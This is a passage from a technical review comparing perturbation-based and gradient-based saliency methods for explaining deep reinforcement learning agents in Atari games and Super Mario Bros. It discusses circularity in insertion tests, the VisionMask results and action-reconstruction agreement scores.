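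The other games partly repeat the pattern. In Frostbite, black occlusion scored 5.65 and grey occlusion 0.50 in the black Q-value test, but 0.56 and 3.54 in the noise test. In the main comparison, no method beat random maps in the noise test for the advantage in Frostbite or Space Invaders, although the extra runs with grey occlusion and blurred SARFA did. LIME was best on most measures in Breakout, but results there varied widely between states. Its highest average was 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6.

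Areas above 1 suggest a problem with the test itself. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so an area of 3.08 means that the partly covered frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the complete frame. The agents sometimes gave even a fully covered frame a higher value than the original. Part of a high score may therefore come from finding pixels that make the network overestimate the value of frames it was never trained on. Dividing by the original Q-value adds to the problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, these values ranged from about 1 to 50, so the same absolute error has about fifty times as much effect on the score at the bottom of that range as at the top.

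### Judging perturbation scores by perturbation

The insertion test has a circularity problem when the scores it judges also come from covering pixels. The agent with two shields and two coins shows how this works. Its preference for entering the room is $g = 3\min(x_1,1) + x_2 - 2$. Replacement by 0 ranks the shields first, and replacement by 1 ranks the coins first. An insertion test that restores one feature at a time gives these values of $g$:

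| Values at the start | Shields restored first | Coins restored first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −2, then 1, then 3 | −2, then 0, then 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 2, then 2, then 3 | 2, then 3, then 3 |

Restoring the shields first is better if the test starts from 0, and restoring the coins first is better if it starts from 1, so each ranking does better on the test that uses its own replacement value. The test can reveal that a method computes its scores badly, but not which replacement value is right.

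Using a different fill for the test doesn't solve the problem, because a map can then fail simply for measuring something different from the test. Huber and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that none of the methods finds the most relevant region in general, so researchers should decide what they want to know before they choose a method. For example, SARFA maps of Ms. Pac-Man made with a black fill show which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, because the game's background is black.

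The way they chose the settings is also circular. They rated 4,918 combinations of settings by the insertion test on ten states, then used the same kind of test for the final comparison. This treats the explanation methods equally, but the random maps had no settings to tune, so the comparison with them is somewhat biased in the methods' favour.

The tuning also shows how sensitive the methods are to arbitrary settings. The ratings below are for the blur method, in standardised units where a higher number is better:

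| Radius of the blur | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3.08 | 0.94 | −0.84 | −3.94 | 0.68 |

A radius of 7 pixels was the worst setting in this table, while a radius of 9 was almost as good as a radius of 3. The ratings are rough because they come from only ten states. But a user who picked a radius because the maps looked reasonable would have no reason to expect such a difference.

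Evaluating gradient maps with an insertion test would raise the same problem, because the result would depend on the fill, as it did when Han and colleagues compared methods on other networks.

### A mask trained for the test

The circularity is strongest in VisionMask (2024), the second network that Zuo and colleagues train to find the pixels behind an agent's action. It produces a mask $m$ for each possible action, with values between 0 and 1. The mask for the agent's chosen action splits the frame $s$ into two images, with a reference value $r$ filling the gaps:

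$$s_m = s\odot m + r\odot(1-m), \qquad s_{\tilde m} = s\odot(1-m) + r\odot m$$

VisionMask trains the mask network so that the policy chooses its original action on $s_m$ and is undecided on $s_{\tilde m}$. Penalties keep the masks small and smooth. The policy's weights stay fixed, but gradients pass back through it to the mask network. VisionMask therefore both replaces pixels and uses the policy's gradients, although Zuo and colleagues present it as an alternative to perturbation.

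They compared it with LIME, RISE, SARFA and the blur method on Super Mario Bros. and three Atari games. RISE was the strongest competitor on two measures, the share of frames in which the agent kept its action after masking and the area under the insertion curve:

| Game | Action kept, VisionMask | Action kept, RISE | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.908 | 0.805 | 0.422 | 0.380 |
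| Enduro | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.402 | 0.391 |
| Seaquest | 0.953 | 0.920 | 0.343 | 0.290 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.977 | 0.926 | 0.628 | 0.458 |

The gain was large in Ms. Pac-Man and tiny in Enduro. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, and a lower area is better. When the test covered the whole frame, SARFA did slightly better than VisionMask in Enduro (0.333 against 0.349) and Ms. Pac-Man (0.188 against 0.196). The paper still describes VisionMask as the best method in every environment. It doesn't compare VisionMask with any gradient method.

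VisionMask's clearest advantage is speed. Once trained, it produced masks for 970 Mario frames in 10 seconds, while RISE took about 52 minutes and LIME almost 26 hours.

Its gains in fidelity are harder to interpret, because both the training and the tests reward a mask for preserving the agent's action under the same fill. Zuo and colleagues matched the fill to each game's background, and in Mario and Enduro the fill changed from frame to frame. The other methods computed their scores with their own perturbations, so any mismatch with the test's fill could hurt only their results.

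A trained mask could also influence the policy directly. The masked input contains borders between the frame and the fill, and training might produce shapes that trigger the right action without revealing the pixels that originally caused it. The smoothness penalty discourages fine patterns of this kind but doesn't rule them out.

The poor results of the blur method and SARFA may have another cause. In Mario, the agent kept its action in only 17 per cent of frames after masking with either method. Most of the scores may have been so low that the frame faded into the fill. This is more likely than Zuo and colleagues' suggestion that the maps include almost every pixel, because a mask close to 1 everywhere would leave the frame nearly unchanged, and the agent would almost always keep its action. If the scores were that low, rescaling the maps could greatly improve the result without changing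 how the pixels rank.

The examples that remove individual objects are easier to interpret. When the researchers removed two Piranha Plants that VisionMask had marked, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. In another frame, removing a brick wall changed his action, but removing the ground behind him didn't. Each removal directly tests whether an object affected the agent's action, but only for the fill that replaced it. These are also selected cases.

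### Rebuilding the agent's action

A test can avoid this circularity by leaving the frame unchanged and using the scores to predict what the agent does. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes an importance score for each possible action for every object, such as a food pellet, and counts the highest-scoring action as that object's vote. Only objects within a certain distance of the player are counted. The predicted action is the one with the most votes, and the agreement is the share of frames in which it matches the agent's real action.

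The study tested two perturbation methods and three gradient methods on the same agents, using thousands of frames from each game. In "binary" Pac-Man, the network receives grids of zeros and ones that mark where things are, and in the other games it receives images.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Pac-Man | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
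| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

(These numbers come from the paper's appendix. Its main table differs slightly for two of the games but has the same winner in each.)

Occlusion outperformed the other methods everywhere except in Space Invaders, where the plain gradient did best. Occlusion's lead was large only in binary Pac-Man, where the gradient methods did little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four possible moves. There, changing a 1 to a 0 removes a pellet and produces a position that can occur in the game, whereas a gradient describes the effect of removing a tiny fraction of a pellet, which never happens. Han and colleagues recommend occlusion over gradients for this kind of input.

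With images, occlusion's lead over the best gradient method shrank to 0.02 in both Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. A second version of the vote gives more weight to nearby objects instead of excluding distant ones. This version increased occlusion's lead in Ms. Pac-Man (0.32 against 0.18 for SmoothGrad), but the two methods were still almost equal in Breakout, and SmoothGrad did better in Space Invaders.

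The test judges scores without running the policy on covered frames, but it depends on the voting rule. The researchers had to define distance separately for each game, and they reported the cutoff that gave the highest agreement. In the Pac-Man games, they counted only votes from food. In every game with images, the prediction was wrong in more than half of the frames, and either the scores or the rule could have caused the errors. For example, if two ghosts block both ends of a corridor, the right move depends on both together, and adding up a separate vote for each may not reveal it.

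### Why the tests disagree

The blur method did well in one test and badly in others. It found the planted hints in three games, yet its maps barely depended on the output layer, and in Ms. Pac-Man its insertion scores were close to those of random maps. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things:

| Test | What it measures | Why a faithful map could still fail |
|---|---|---|
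| Planted hints | Whether the map finds information the agent is known to have | The agent may not use the hint in every frame |
| Edited game states | Whether a person's explanation of the map holds in new situations | The person may have misread the map |
| Random weights | Whether the map depends on what the network learned | A fixed drawing style can make maps look alike |
| Insertion | Whether the ranking predicts the output on partly covered frames | The test may use a different fill |
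| Rebuilt actions | Whether the scores predict the agent's action | The voting rule may be too simple |

The blur method adds up the changes for all actions, so its maps can correctly show where a policy gets its information but not which action that information favours. The method revealed that one agent was reading its moves from the top of the screen, but it would not explain why the agent went left in a particular frame.

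Only Atrey and colleagues and *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested both families on the same agents. Atrey and colleagues found similar failures in both. *Reconstructing Actions* found an advantage for occlusion, but it was clear only in Pac-Man. Rosynski and colleagues judged their gradient maps by eye, so their study can't settle the comparison.

None of these experiments measured how complicated a policy's decision boundary was or checked whether the maps got worse where the boundary was more folded. One could do this by comparing frames with a large action gap to frames with a small one, using the same agents, or by training several networks for the same game and measuring how abruptly their outputs change. Most of the studies explained only one trained agent per game, so they can't show how much the results would vary between networks that play equally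 well.
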